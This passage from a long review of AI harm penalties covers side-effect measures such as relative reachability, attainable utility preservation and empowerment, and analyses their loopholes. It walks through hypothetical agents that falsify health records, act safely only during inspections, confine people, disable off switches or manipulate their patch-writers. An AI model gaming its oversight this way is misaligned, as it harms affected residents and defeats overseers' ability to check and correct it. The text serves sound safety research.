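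They therefore measured the average of the worst 10% of episodes, a statistic called conditional value at risk. Across three navigation tasks, it was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit, even for the algorithm that met the limit on average. Tighter constraints, including some aimed directly at the worst episodes, didn't help where hazards were dense, because the robots stopped doing the task before their worst episodes became safe. On simulated running tasks, several methods made the worst episodes safe with little loss of performance. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tasks explain the difference, because a runner can often be fast and safe in the same episode, while a robot crossing crowded ground seldom can.

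*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) instead limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold. This rules out frequent disasters, but an episode far over the threshold counts the same as one just over it.

Another remedy is to judge every episode separately, so that good episodes can't make up for a bad one. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, did this in a survival game where killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. Their score for an episode with return R and v killings is

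σ(12(k + 0.5 − v)) × R − v

Here k is the number of killings allowed, and σ is a smooth function that is close to 1 when its argument is well above zero and close to 0 when it is well below. With k = 1 and a return of 34, an episode with one killing scores about 33, and an episode with two killings scores about −2. The table compares this rule with an adjustable weight and a fixed weight.

| Training method | Average return | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst 10% of episodes |
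|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by episode, k = 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Adjustable weight | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with the fixed weight looks much the worst, but it also killed nearly twice as often overall, so its result partly reflects a low weight. Comparing the other two agents is fairer, and it shows a real but small gain from judging by episode. The gain was larger in a second test, where the agents were allowed to harvest only a limited amount of wood. The agent judged by episode exceeded its limit by more than one unit in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the agent with the adjustable weight, although one training run in that test collapsed. Singh and colleagues could not tell the methods apart from averages alone.

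### Putting harm first

Designers who don't want any amount of reward to justify a death can rank avoiding harm above reward instead of weighing one against the other. In this lexical order, the agent first picks the options with the least expected harm and considers reward only to break ties. This amounts to making the penalty's weight, λ, infinite.

Expected harm is so fine-grained that two options almost never tie exactly. Suppose the lorries that bring materials for the clean plant add one in a billion to the chance of a fatal road accident. Building nothing then has the lower expected harm, so the agent builds nothing, however much the plant would earn or however many people it would employ. A constrained problem with d = 0 has the same defect, because harm never quite falls to zero and λ keeps rising.

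The opposite rule, which forbids only acts that are certain to kill, would let an agent run a 99% risk of killing someone.

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes rounding as a middle course. For each act, the agent calculates the expected number of violations of a duty, such as the number of people killed, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of n. It chooses the act with the lowest rounded figure and breaks ties by expected value. With n = 0.01, anything below 0.005 rounds to zero. The example below adds invented death risks to the factory town.

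| | Expected killings | Rounded | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean plant | 0.001 | 0 | 30 |
| Cheap plant | 0.2 | 0.20 | 50 |

Under a strict lexical order, the agent would build nothing. With rounding, it builds the clean plant, as long as the plant's benefits outweigh a 0.001 chance of a death. No increase in earnings could make it choose the cheap plant.

Barrington rounds the expected number of killings, not the probability, so the cut-off depends on how bad the outcome would be, as MacAskill and Mogensen think it must. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people counts as 1,000 expected deaths. Rounding also gives sensible answers when every option is dangerous. If one act has a 30.2% chance of killing someone and another has a 30.1% chance, both round to 0.30, so the agent can choose the first if it does far more good.

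Designers still have to choose a number, n, and Barrington says only that it depends on context. Choosing n means deciding how much risk counts as none, which designers would otherwise have decided by choosing λ.

### A thousand small risks

Suppose an agent can perform 1,000 acts, each with a separate 0.004 chance of killing someone, and each valuable enough to justify that chance on an ordinary weighing. With n = 0.01, the risk from each act rounds to zero, so the agent performs them all. On average, this kills four people, and the chance that nobody dies is under 2%. The agent would refuse a single act that carried all of these risks together.

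Barrington foresees this kind of case in a footnote and replies that the rounding could become finer once the agent has taken some risk. If n drops to 0.005 after the first act, the next risk of 0.004 rounds up to 0.005, and the agent stops.

This blocks the sequence, but if n keeps shrinking towards zero, the agent will eventually refuse to drive to the shops. If n stops shrinking at some level, say 0.001, the agent can take risks of 0.0004 as often as it likes, and 10,000 of them again add up to four expected deaths. A yearly allowance would be a compromise, but then an errand in January could use up the risk needed for a rescue in December. If the agent is software, 1,000 copies could each take one risk with no earlier risks on its record, so the designers would have to keep one shared record of risk for all of them.

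### The revolver

Barrington's agent also violates the sure-thing principle, a rule of rational choice. Under this principle, if you ought to do something when a claim is true and also when it is false, you ought to do it even if you don't know whether the claim is true.

In his example, Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in line, firing will kill her, but many other people will die if he doesn't fire. If an empty chamber is in line, firing will only frighten her, and nobody is in danger.

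Barrington stipulates that a 1% risk of killing is small enough to round to zero, which requires an n above 0.02. Ronnie may therefore decide by expected value, and he should pull the trigger if enough lives are at stake. Yet if he knew the loaded chamber was in line, he would have to hold fire, because he would be certain to kill Amber. If he knew an empty one was in line, he should also hold fire, because he would have no reason to scare her.

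Some theorists argue that agents who break such rules can be led through a series of choices that leaves them worse off, and that advanced AI systems will therefore learn to stop breaking them. Barrington replies that someone with absolute duties doesn't judge acts by outcomes alone, so a worse outcome needn't count as a failure. He adds that training needn't push the agent away from absolute duties. Designers could punish it for prescribing a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the pill works. Or they could train one module to propose plans and another to veto the risky ones, and the first would learn not to propose plans the second will reject.

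These replies answer the charge of irrationality, but they don't show that the violation is harmless in practice. Suppose 500 people will die if the loaded chamber is in line and Ronnie doesn't fire. If he acts without looking, he fires, and 0.01 deaths are expected. If he can first open the revolver and look, he will hold fire whatever he sees, and 5 deaths are expected. Both plans round to zero killings, so he chooses between them by expected value and doesn't look, even if looking takes no time or effort.

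An AI system built this way could have a reason to skip a safety check or to keep its vetoing module poorly informed. This would be rare, because a check usually helps an agent avoid doing harm and so also raises expected value. It would happen when the check might reveal that a forbidden act would do more good than harm. Designers could make the check compulsory, but then 500 people would die in one case out of a hundred.

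## Counting healthy people, and the loopholes

Weights, limits and rounding all require a figure for harm, and designers often can't calculate one. They may instead count something easier, such as how many people in the town are healthy.

### Why a count is tempting

Beckers and colleagues found more than 29 references to harm in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act, which assigns each system a risk class based on how severe and how probable the harm is. Anyone applying such a rule has to measure the harm to each person and then combine the measurements for different people. Counting healthy people avoids both problems, because each person is either healthy or not, and the results can simply be added up.

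A count also needs less information. The harm penalty that Richens and colleagues propose requires a causal model, but designers can estimate a count from the recovery rates in an ordinary trial. The penalty based on a count is

λ × max(0, H₀ − H₁)

H₀ is the number of people who will be healthy if the agent takes the null action, and H₁ is the number if it takes the action it is considering.

In the factory town, 100 of the 1,000 people are ill at the start. Suppose the agent can build the cheap plant and spend 5 of its earnings on a clinic that cures 20 of the ill people.

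| | Build nothing | Clean plant | Cheap plant | Cheap plant with clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 0 | 30 | 50 | 45 |
| Made ill by the fumes | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Cured | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Healthy people at the end | 890 | 890 | 870 | 890 |
| Score with the count, λ = 2 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 45 |
| Score person by person, λ = 2 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 5 |

With the clinic, the number of healthy people is the same as if the agent had built nothing, so a penalty based on that number is zero at any λ, and the agent prefers this option to the clean plant. A person-by-person penalty still counts the 20 people who fell ill, so the score is 45 − 40 = 5.

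The two penalties differ in when they discard gains. The person-by-person version sets each person's gain to zero and then adds up the losses. The count adds gains and losses together first, so it equals λ × max(0, harm − benefit), and harm goes unpenalised if other people benefit as much. This offsetting is between people, whereas the agent that put the vase back on the belt was offsetting over time. The count also gives the least harm consistent with a trial's recovery rates, so it is the estimate most favourable to the agent.

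Some people would accept the trade, since health officials with fixed budgets routinely compare totals. But the agent doesn't have to make it. It could build both the clean plant and the clinic, which would earn 25 and leave 910 people healthy. The agent gets no credit for the extra 20 healthy people, so it still prefers to earn 45.

### Loopholes and patches

The agent could restore the total more easily by recruiting 20 healthy workers from elsewhere, or waiting for 20 births, than by curing people. If designers switched from the number of healthy people to their share of the population, the agent would gain when ill people left or died. The deaths of the 100 people who were ill at the start would raise the share from 90% to 100%. A better patch is to count only the 1,000 people on a fixed list. This excludes recruits and newborns, but it still allows the trade with the clinic and doesn't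 protect children born later. Checking each person on the list separately would prevent the trade, but that is the person-by-person penalty again, with all its estimation problems.

Someone also has to define "healthy". Suppose it means having at least 80% of normal lung capacity. A plant that reduced everyone's capacity from 95% to 81% would then count as making nobody ill. An agent with influence over the local health board might get the threshold lowered to 70%. Designers can prevent that by freezing the definition, but the agent can still reduce people's lung capacity to the threshold without penalty. The definition of "human" can be exploited too. If the software identifies people by their entries in the population register, the agent can make an unregistered migrant ill without penalty.

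An agent can raise its score more easily by changing what health records show. If it learns from recorded diagnoses, closing the town's testing laboratory may improve its score as much as sparing 20 people from illness would. Designers could have outside auditors examine the residents and keep the results where the agent can't alter them. But the agent might then pay ill people to miss their appointments, or run the plant cleanly only during the week of the inspection.

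The agent gains nothing by raising the count above 890, so it has no reason to lock people up merely to improve their health. But if it builds the cheap plant, keeping the 20 most exposed people indoors all year may cost less than fitting filters. Those people would stay healthy, so there would be no penalty. Designers could count only people who are healthy and free to leave home, but the agent could still frighten them into staying in. A penalty based on what people remain able to do, rather than on their health, would cover confinement more directly.

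Fraud needn't make anyone ill either, so an agent that paid for its plant by emptying the residents' pension fund would leave the count of healthy people at 890. Designers can add savings to the list of things to protect, but the agent could then take something else that isn't on it. The negative rights that Bajgar and Horenovsky propose would make a better starting list, because they already cover property as well as life. They still would not cover every loss. If the town's only doctor leaves to work for the factory, the residents are worse off, but nobody has violated their rights.

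Any counting date leaves out the harm that comes after it. If the count is on 31 December, fumes that cause cancer ten years later carry no penalty. Counting 30 years later would include the cancers, but by then many of the 1,000 people will have died or fallen ill for other reasons, and 20 extra cases will be hard to predict. Designers could instead count every year and give later years less weight. With a discount of 5% a year, an illness 30 years away counts about a fifth as much as one today.

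A count of the town's healthy residents falls when one becomes ill, whoever caused the illness, so the agent gains nothing by hiring a contractor to burn its waste in the town. It does gain if the contractor dumps the waste in the next valley, whose residents aren't counted. Designers could count everyone in the world, but then a cure anywhere would offset an illness in the town, and nobody can predict the health of 8 billion people to within 20 cases. If they penalise only the illnesses the agent itself causes, they have to decide when the acts of a contractor, a customer or another AI system count as the agent's own.

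### A counter that never goes down

Several of these tricks work because a total that has fallen can rise again. In *Chaining the evil genie*, the blogger titotal (2022) proposes a death counter that can only go up. An AI that makes paperclips would earn reward for each one only while the counter stood at zero. Killing one person to save five would still raise the counter.

A similar threshold applies to lost life-years. The AI estimates every person's lifespan with and without an action, and adds up only the decreases. Suppose the threshold is 100 life-years, and an action takes two years from each of 60 people while giving five years to each of 1,000 others. The decreases total 120 life-years, so the AI loses its reward even though the others gain 5,000.

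titotal combines the counter with a ceiling on the task and a time limit. In the full version, the AI is to make at most a million paperclips within a year, for under $10,000, without causing any death or shortening any group's lives by more than ten years. The ceiling removes most of the benefit of seizing the world's resources, and the time limit rules out long preparations. As for confinement, titotal argues that nobody could imprison or freeze all of humanity without at least one fatal accident. This is plausible for billions of people, but it wouldn't help 20 people kept indoors beside a factory.

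The proposal is a response to a familiar exchange about AI risk, in which one person suggests a goal, another finds a catastrophic loophole, and they repeat this until the first gives up. titotal thinks the exchange shows less than people suppose. A first patch might lower the chance of catastrophe from 99% to 90%, and another to 80%. Each new loophole is harder to exploit than the last, and every AI has limits. Designers therefore only need to make the remaining loopholes too difficult for the AI, or less rewarding than doing its job.

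In the comments on *Chaining the evil genie*, Lumpyproletariat objects that patches fail together because the same people think of them. If an attacker has a 50% chance of breaching a red brick wall, adding a blue one doesn't reduce the chance to 25%, because whatever breaks the first will probably break the second. titotal replies that some constraints make a task practically impossible, such as a one-second limit on conquering medieval France. This reply supports time limits, which work whatever method the AI chooses, better than it supports a death counter, which works only if its designers have defined death and causation well.

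Another commenter, Mauricio, points out that severe constraints make an AI less useful, since one that considers only the next minute can't plan far ahead. titotal answers that even loose constraints help. A ceiling of a trillion paperclips would hardly affect the business, but would reduce the expected benefit of taking over the world by about 50 orders of magnitude.

The counter also has defects. titotal suggests that an action should trip it if the chance of a death is above 90%, with a further check every ten minutes on everything the AI has done so far. If that check also uses 90%, the AI could take 21 separate actions that each have a 10% chance of killing someone. The chance of at least one death would be 89%, so the counter would stay at zero even though the expected number of deaths is 2.1. By contrast, if the AI includes remote effects and the paralysis argument is right, almost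 any act will eventually lead to someone's death, so the counter would trip at once.

After that, the penalty deters nothing, because the AI can earn no more reward whatever it does, and even a hundred more deaths would not lower its total. The result is worse if designers use the counter to trigger a single deduction of, say, 1,000 points. An AI that has already killed someone by accident would go on earning reward and could kill again without a further deduction. Deducting points for every death would restore the deterrent, but the penalty would then be an ordinary harm weight, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

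People could also trip the counter deliberately, by killing someone and announcing that they did it because of the AI. titotal treats this as an advantage, since it gives people a defence against an AI that tries to subjugate them. But it also lets a saboteur remove the deterrent, and gives the AI a reason to monitor anyone who might try this.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the reference site Arbital, explains why patches may keep failing. If designers penalise an agent's best option, the agent is likely to choose the most similar option that the penalty doesn't cover.

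In the article's main example, programmers build an AI to make people happy. When it plans to give people heroin, they subtract 100 points for doing so, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise all known drugs, and it starts looking for a new drug. After further patches, it considers building a separate machine to administer the heroin, then paying people to do it, then advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily. The AI behaves well between these episodes, so each patch seems to have worked until the AI can think of more options.

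The factory agent could go through a similar sequence. Suppose the cheap plant earns 49 if the agent spends 1 on falsifying records, 48 if it spends 2 on recruiting healthy workers, and 45 with the clinic. If designers block these options one at a time, the agent moves from 49 to 48 to 45. It builds the clean plant only after they have blocked every option that earns more than 30.

According to Arbital, this pattern should appear only when an agent is searching for whatever achieves its goal, it has too many options for anyone to check, and its designers can't define exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses is too simple for the problem to arise. If a program has to avoid the centre square, nobody needs to worry that it will find another square that isn't quite the centre but works almost as well. Chess is complicated, but programmers can define winning exactly, so they don't need a growing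 list of bad moves.

The article recommends whitelisting, or letting an AI choose only from approved kinds of plan. In a comment on the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that anyone will build an AI to maximise some quantity minus an ad hoc penalty, because that approach "looks totally doomed". He would rather build systems that don't maximise an explicitly defined quantity.

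Most of the support for the argument comes from imagined cases and from people who obey the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. A comment on the online essay *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a real case. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame, and it repeatedly found similar strategies that were still legal after the rules changed. The essay discusses whether an AI could infer the general rule behind a set of example patches, as designers hope when they train a system on people's labels of harmful behaviour. The AI might instead learn to manipulate whoever writes the patches.

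The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, considers loopholes one of the two biggest obstacles to limiting how an AI pursues long-term goals. (The other is giving the limits the right weight, and Carlsmith favours finite weights over absolute prohibitions.) If designers try to stop an AI from seizing power by making it unwilling to lie, it may look for a way to seize power without lying. By the same argument, an AI with perfect human morals would look for an honest and virtuous way to seize power.

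The problem is more serious the more ways the AI has to seize power. If it has thousands, forbidding those that involve lying would leave many others open, but a short list of prohibitions may be enough if designers have also restricted the AI's access and abilities so that only a few ways remain. So titotal and Arbital disagree mainly about how capable the AI will be, and they can both be right about different systems.

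Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about systems of intermediate ability. Designers can name many of the most dangerous kinds of behaviour in advance, and can ask other AI systems to look for gaps in the instructions. They might also state the general aim instead of listing examples. But a concept can stop applying as an AI's understanding of the world changes. If designers had defined lying in terms of Newtonian physics, the definition might not work once the AI thought in terms of quantum mechanics, and a definition of health could fail in the same way.

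### What happens to whatever the list leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about incomplete lists. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point an agent can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The agent maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

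Their first theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could get a higher score by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, so it would not yet have settled.

The paper illustrates the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being. The true value is the sum of these four numbers, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table adds an invented starting point and assumes that none of the four numbers can fall below zero.

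| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6 | 18.6 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy improves throughout, but the true value rises at first and then falls below where it started. Anyone who checked only the early results would conclude that the proxy worked.

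A second theorem gives conditions under which the true value eventually falls below any given level. If the agent changes the world far enough in any direction, the result must be either impossible or bad, a condition the paper expresses mathematically as compactness. At least one missing attribute must also be able to fall far enough. In the table none can, so the loss stops at 14.1.

The penalised count doesn't quite fit this model, because the agent gains nothing from raising the number of healthy people above 890. But the proof of the first theorem requires only one attribute that the agent always gains from increasing, and earnings are such an attribute. If taking away residents' liberty or savings always lets the agent earn a little more, it will take away as much as it can while keeping 890 people healthy.

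A ceiling on earnings, like the one that *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* recommends, would stop this once the agent reached it. Bajgar and Horenovsky point out that the ceiling also limits how much risk to people's rights the agent will accept, but they doubt that every task can have a ceiling. Suppose someone wants as many happy descendants as possible. To stay under a ceiling, a designer could score 100 descendants as 90 and 1,000 as 99, which keeps the outcomes in order but changes the agent's attitude to risk. If having no descendants scores zero, a 20% chance of 1,000 descendants now scores 19.8 on average, far less than the 90 for a certain 100. On the original scale, it scored twice as much as the certain 100.

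Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. The first is for the agent to keep every attribute missing from the proxy exactly as it was. Any improvement in the proxy is then a real improvement, but they admit that a large and unknown set of attributes is hard to protect. The second is for designers to revise the proxy at regular intervals to include whichever attributes currently give the most value for the resources used. At the start of the example, those attributes are revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, they give equal value, and the designers should stop the agent or change the proxy. Regular revision works if the agent makes only small changes between revisions and never wastes resources. If the agent might destroy something valuable for a tiny gain, the safest policy is to switch it off at once.

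### When a rough count is good enough

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but thinks compactness is the wrong test of whether a proxy will do damage. Neth's example has two valued features, x and y, such as health and liberty. Neither can fall below zero, and 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. The true value is x + y and the proxy is x alone, so an agent maximising the proxy ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. If both features start at 3, the true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. It also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can do damage then too.

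Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some feature missing from the proxy is now above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. It holds if both features start at 3, but not if they start at 2. It probably holds for liberty in most towns, since few people would give up all their liberty for any amount of earnings. A proxy that leaves out liberty would then eventually make things worse, but the theorem doesn't show how soon, and the proxy may do good before that.

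Designers also have to consider the resources that better measurement would use. The best possible state in the example is worth about 6.64. If measuring both features uses resources worth 3, pursuing that state yields a net value of about 3.64. When both features start at 2, the proxy is the best choice, because it yields 4.25 and doing nothing yields 4. When both start at 3, doing nothing is better.

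Neth suggests "chill optimization", which means running the agent on the best available proxy and stopping it when things start to get worse. People have to notice the decline in time, and the agent must allow them to switch it off. They also have to work out whether the agent caused the decline, which again raises the question of what would have happened without it.

For a fixed list of people, the count gives the same penalty as the person-by-person version if an action leaves nobody healthier than they would otherwise have been. The clean plant and the plain cheap plant both meet this condition. If the town's engineers draw up a short list of plants, they can look for any that also cure people and assess those separately. They would also have to check for fraud, confinement and delayed illness, which is practical for a handful of designs. Once the agent can invent its own plans, the engineers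 no longer know which trades to look for.

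## Penalising lost options instead of harm

When an agent can invent its own plans, designers can't list every kind of damage in advance. They can instead penalise the loss of options, which tends to accompany damage of any kind. A worker with a crushed hand can do less than before, and so can a factory with a broken machine. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, point out that spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. Even if the designers specified the wrong goal, an agent that keeps a wide range of goals achievable will probably keep the right one achievable too.

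Researchers have proposed several measures of lost options, which differ in how they count options and in whose options they count.

### States within reach

Relative reachability is the measure of change behind the sushi, vase and box results described earlier. It starts from how easily the agent can get from one state of the world, x, to another, y:

R(x; y) = E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the agent needs by the best route, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state two steps away has 0.81, and a state the agent can't reach has 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

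penalty = (1/|S|) × Σ max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(current; s))

Here |S| is the number of states. Suppose a board has two squares, and a person beside it is either well or ill. The agent starts on the left square and the person starts well. In one step, the agent can move to the other square or make the person ill. The table gives the reachability of each state after each act, with doing nothing as the baseline.

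| State | Do nothing | Move right | Cause an illness the agent can cure in one step | Cause a permanent illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent left, person well | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Agent right, person well | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Agent left, person ill | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent right, person ill | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.475 |

The penalty for causing a permanent illness is ten times the penalty for moving, although nobody told the agent that illness is bad. But if the agent can cure the illness in one step, the penalty for causing it is only the same as for moving, however painful the illness is. Locking the person in a room also gets only this penalty if the agent can unlock the door in one step.

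The measure also penalises some good acts. Suppose the person starts out ill, and the agent can cure her and leave her immune. After that, the agent can no longer reach the two states in which she is ill, so the penalty is 0.475, the same as for the permanent illness. If a task gives a reward of 1 for either act, the agent will accept both when λ is below about 2.1 and neither when λ is above it.

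*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* suggests giving each state its own weight, which the agent could learn from human feedback. Low weights on states of illness would make the penalty for the cure small, but people would then have to judge which states matter, and the measure was meant to make that judgment unnecessary. The exact calculation also requires the reachability of every state from every other, or 100 million values for a world with 10,000 states.

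### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues' own method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of a list of states:

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, null)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, null)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. The agent compares this with the score it could expect after the null action. Dividing by the total makes the penalty independent of the units used to score the goals.

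Suppose the two auxiliary goals on the two-square board are for the agent to be on the right while the person is well, and for the person to be ill. A goal the agent has reached is worth 1, and each step still needed to reach a goal multiplies its value by 0.9.

| | On the right, person well | Person ill | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Move right | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
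| Cause a curable illness | 0.81 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Cause a permanent illness | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total change is the penalty before division. Permanently curing someone who starts out ill gives a total change of 1.09, slightly more than causing a permanent illness. This is because one of the auxiliary goals was to have her ill, and an auxiliary goal doesn't have to be something anybody wants.

In the earlier gridworld tests, some agents penalised only for losses disabled their off switch. A switched-off agent can't pursue any goal, so avoiding shutdown counts as a gain on nearly every goal. The formula therefore penalises gains as well as losses, but this also discourages improvements, such as a repair that makes many goals easier to reach.

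Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small boards, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. On one board, a person paces across the agent's path, and the agent removes him by bumping into him. An ordinary agent walked into him, but an agent with the penalty went around him. The version that planned ahead with a perfect model behaved as intended on all five boards. The version without a model failed only on the board with an off switch, because disabling the switch had little immediate effect on its scores.

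On the box board, five random goals were enough, which supports the idea that damage interferes with many goals at once. The test with the pacing person is weaker evidence about harm because the collision made him disappear from the board. A collision that hurt him but left him pacing would hardly have changed the agent's options.

### Results from SafeLife

SafeLife is a set of larger, more chaotic environments based on John Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid come alive or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the environments, concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

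A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried attainable utility preservation there in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). The agent earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Disturbing green patterns didn't affect its reward, but the researchers recorded how much it did so. They used one auxiliary goal instead of 30. They trained a neural network to compress each view of the board into a single number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The table compares the result with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

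| Task | Reward | Disturbance of green patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% of the unpenalised agent's |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

These are good results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells. But the 28% figure may make the penalty look more effective than it is, because the experimenters chose their settings on that task. When they ran the same settings again in a separate comparison, disturbance was just over half of the unpenalised agent's. They also tested each agent on the boards it had trained on.

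A much simpler penalty, on any change from the starting state, protected green patterns better on two of the three tasks without random cells, but the agent earned less reward. On the task with random cells, the agent usually earned none.

The agent's behaviour also depended on the weight λ, which Turner and colleagues raised gradually during training to a final value of 0.1. With a final value of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and with higher values it stopped moving. They got poor results with four or eight auxiliary goals, which they had expected to help, and couldn't explain why.

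They also prove that the penalty is small for anything the agent can quickly reverse. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, its best possible scores on any goal from those states differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), where the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. With the experiment's γ of 0.97, the limit is 1 for a change that takes one step to reverse, about 8.8 for ten steps and 33.3 for an irreversible change. This lets an agent move crates and put them back later. But the penalty for breaking someone's arm will also be small if the agent can quickly mend it.

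*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts the method by allowing any scoring function in place of the auxiliary goals and adjusting the weight λ while the agent runs. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes and addresses how to choose the weight, but someone still has to say which outcomes are undesirable.

### Whose options count

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure what the agent can still do. If a person is locked in a room and the agent has the key, the agent has lost almost no options, even though the person has lost most of hers. The penalties also shrink as the agent becomes more capable. On the two-square board, the penalty for causing the illness fell from 0.475 to 0.0475 when the agent learned to cure it, although the person suffered just as much until the cure.

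Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* that the agent should count other people's prospects instead. They tested this in a simulated kitchen, where one agent cooks and another uses the kitchen afterwards. For comparison, they trained a second version of the first agent to preserve its own ability to do the next agent's task. In the table, the first figure is the number of extra steps the first agent took, and the second is the number the next agent then needed.

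| What the first agent considers | Salad | Peanuts | Salt | Biscuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its present task | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| Its own future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| The next agent's task | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad case, the first agent has to close the fridge so that the food doesn't spoil. Both agents have the same abilities, so it makes no difference whose options the first agent considers. In the peanut case, the next agent has an allergy. When the first agent considered only its own future, it wiped the kitchen down without disinfecting it, because wiping was enough for its own needs. In the salt case, the first agent is taller than the next. When it considered only its own future, it put the salt on a high shelf, where the next agent took longer to reach it.

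*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes an earlier approach, in which the agent projects some of its own rewards onto others. The agent then doesn't have to learn what they value, but it would make the same mistake about peanuts if it had no allergy itself.

Alamdari and colleagues add a term to the agent's reward when it finishes:

total = α₁ × own reward + α₂ × F

They consider three versions of F. Each uses V(s), the score that another agent can expect if it starts from state s, weighted by the probability P(V) that this is the right description of what someone values:

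- average: Σ P(V) × V(end)
- worst case: the lowest V(end)
- losses only: Σ P(V) × min(V(end), V(start))

In one test, six agents enter a room by different doors to play with a doll, and the first decides where to leave it. If it considers the average outcome for the others, it leaves the doll near the majority. If it considers the worst outcome, it leaves the doll where the longest walk to it is as short as possible. If it counts only losses, it puts the doll back where it found it, because moving it would inconvenience one of the others. If it considers only its own future, it leaves the doll by its own door.

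The losses-only version is a harm penalty. Since min(a, b) equals b − max(0, b − a), F is a fixed amount minus the expected loss to others, measured from the starting state. In the average version, one person's gain can cancel another's loss, as it can in a count of healthy people.

An agent could also be too considerate. In another test, two agents needed the same key to enter a workshop. With α₂ at zero, the first agent left without returning the key, so the second couldn't work. With a small α₂, the first agent returned the key and lost little by doing so. With a large α₂, it carried materials for the second agent and lost more than the second agent gained.

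In all of these tests, the other agents act only after the first has finished. If the first agent scalds someone whose hand heals before her turn to cook, F doesn't change. But if the agent eats the last of its own eggs, which the next cook would have liked, F falls even though nobody has been wronged. The experimenters also gave the agent a description of what the others valued, and left open how it could learn this about real people.

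### Empowerment

Designers can avoid describing what people value by counting what people can do. In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed replacing Asimov's Three Laws with a measure called empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues had introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that a person's choice of action can carry about the state that results:

empowerment = max I(action; resulting state)

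The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. When each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results she can bring about. Four doors to four different rooms give her 2 bits, and if a robot locks three of them, she has 0 bits. The robot can therefore recognise confinement and many injuries as losses of empowerment without a definition of harm.

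However, the measure doesn't distinguish options that people want from options they don't. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* points out that an agent's own empowerment could stay the same if it replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase. Similarly, a robot could take away a musician's four instruments and give her four exercise machines without changing her empowerment.

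*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to assistants that help people write code. The assistant suggests the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability. It stops where the text becomes hard to predict, so it writes the routine parts and leaves the decisions to the programmer. It doesn't have to guess her final goal, but predictable text isn't always good. If most programmers make the same security mistake, the assistant may suggest it too.

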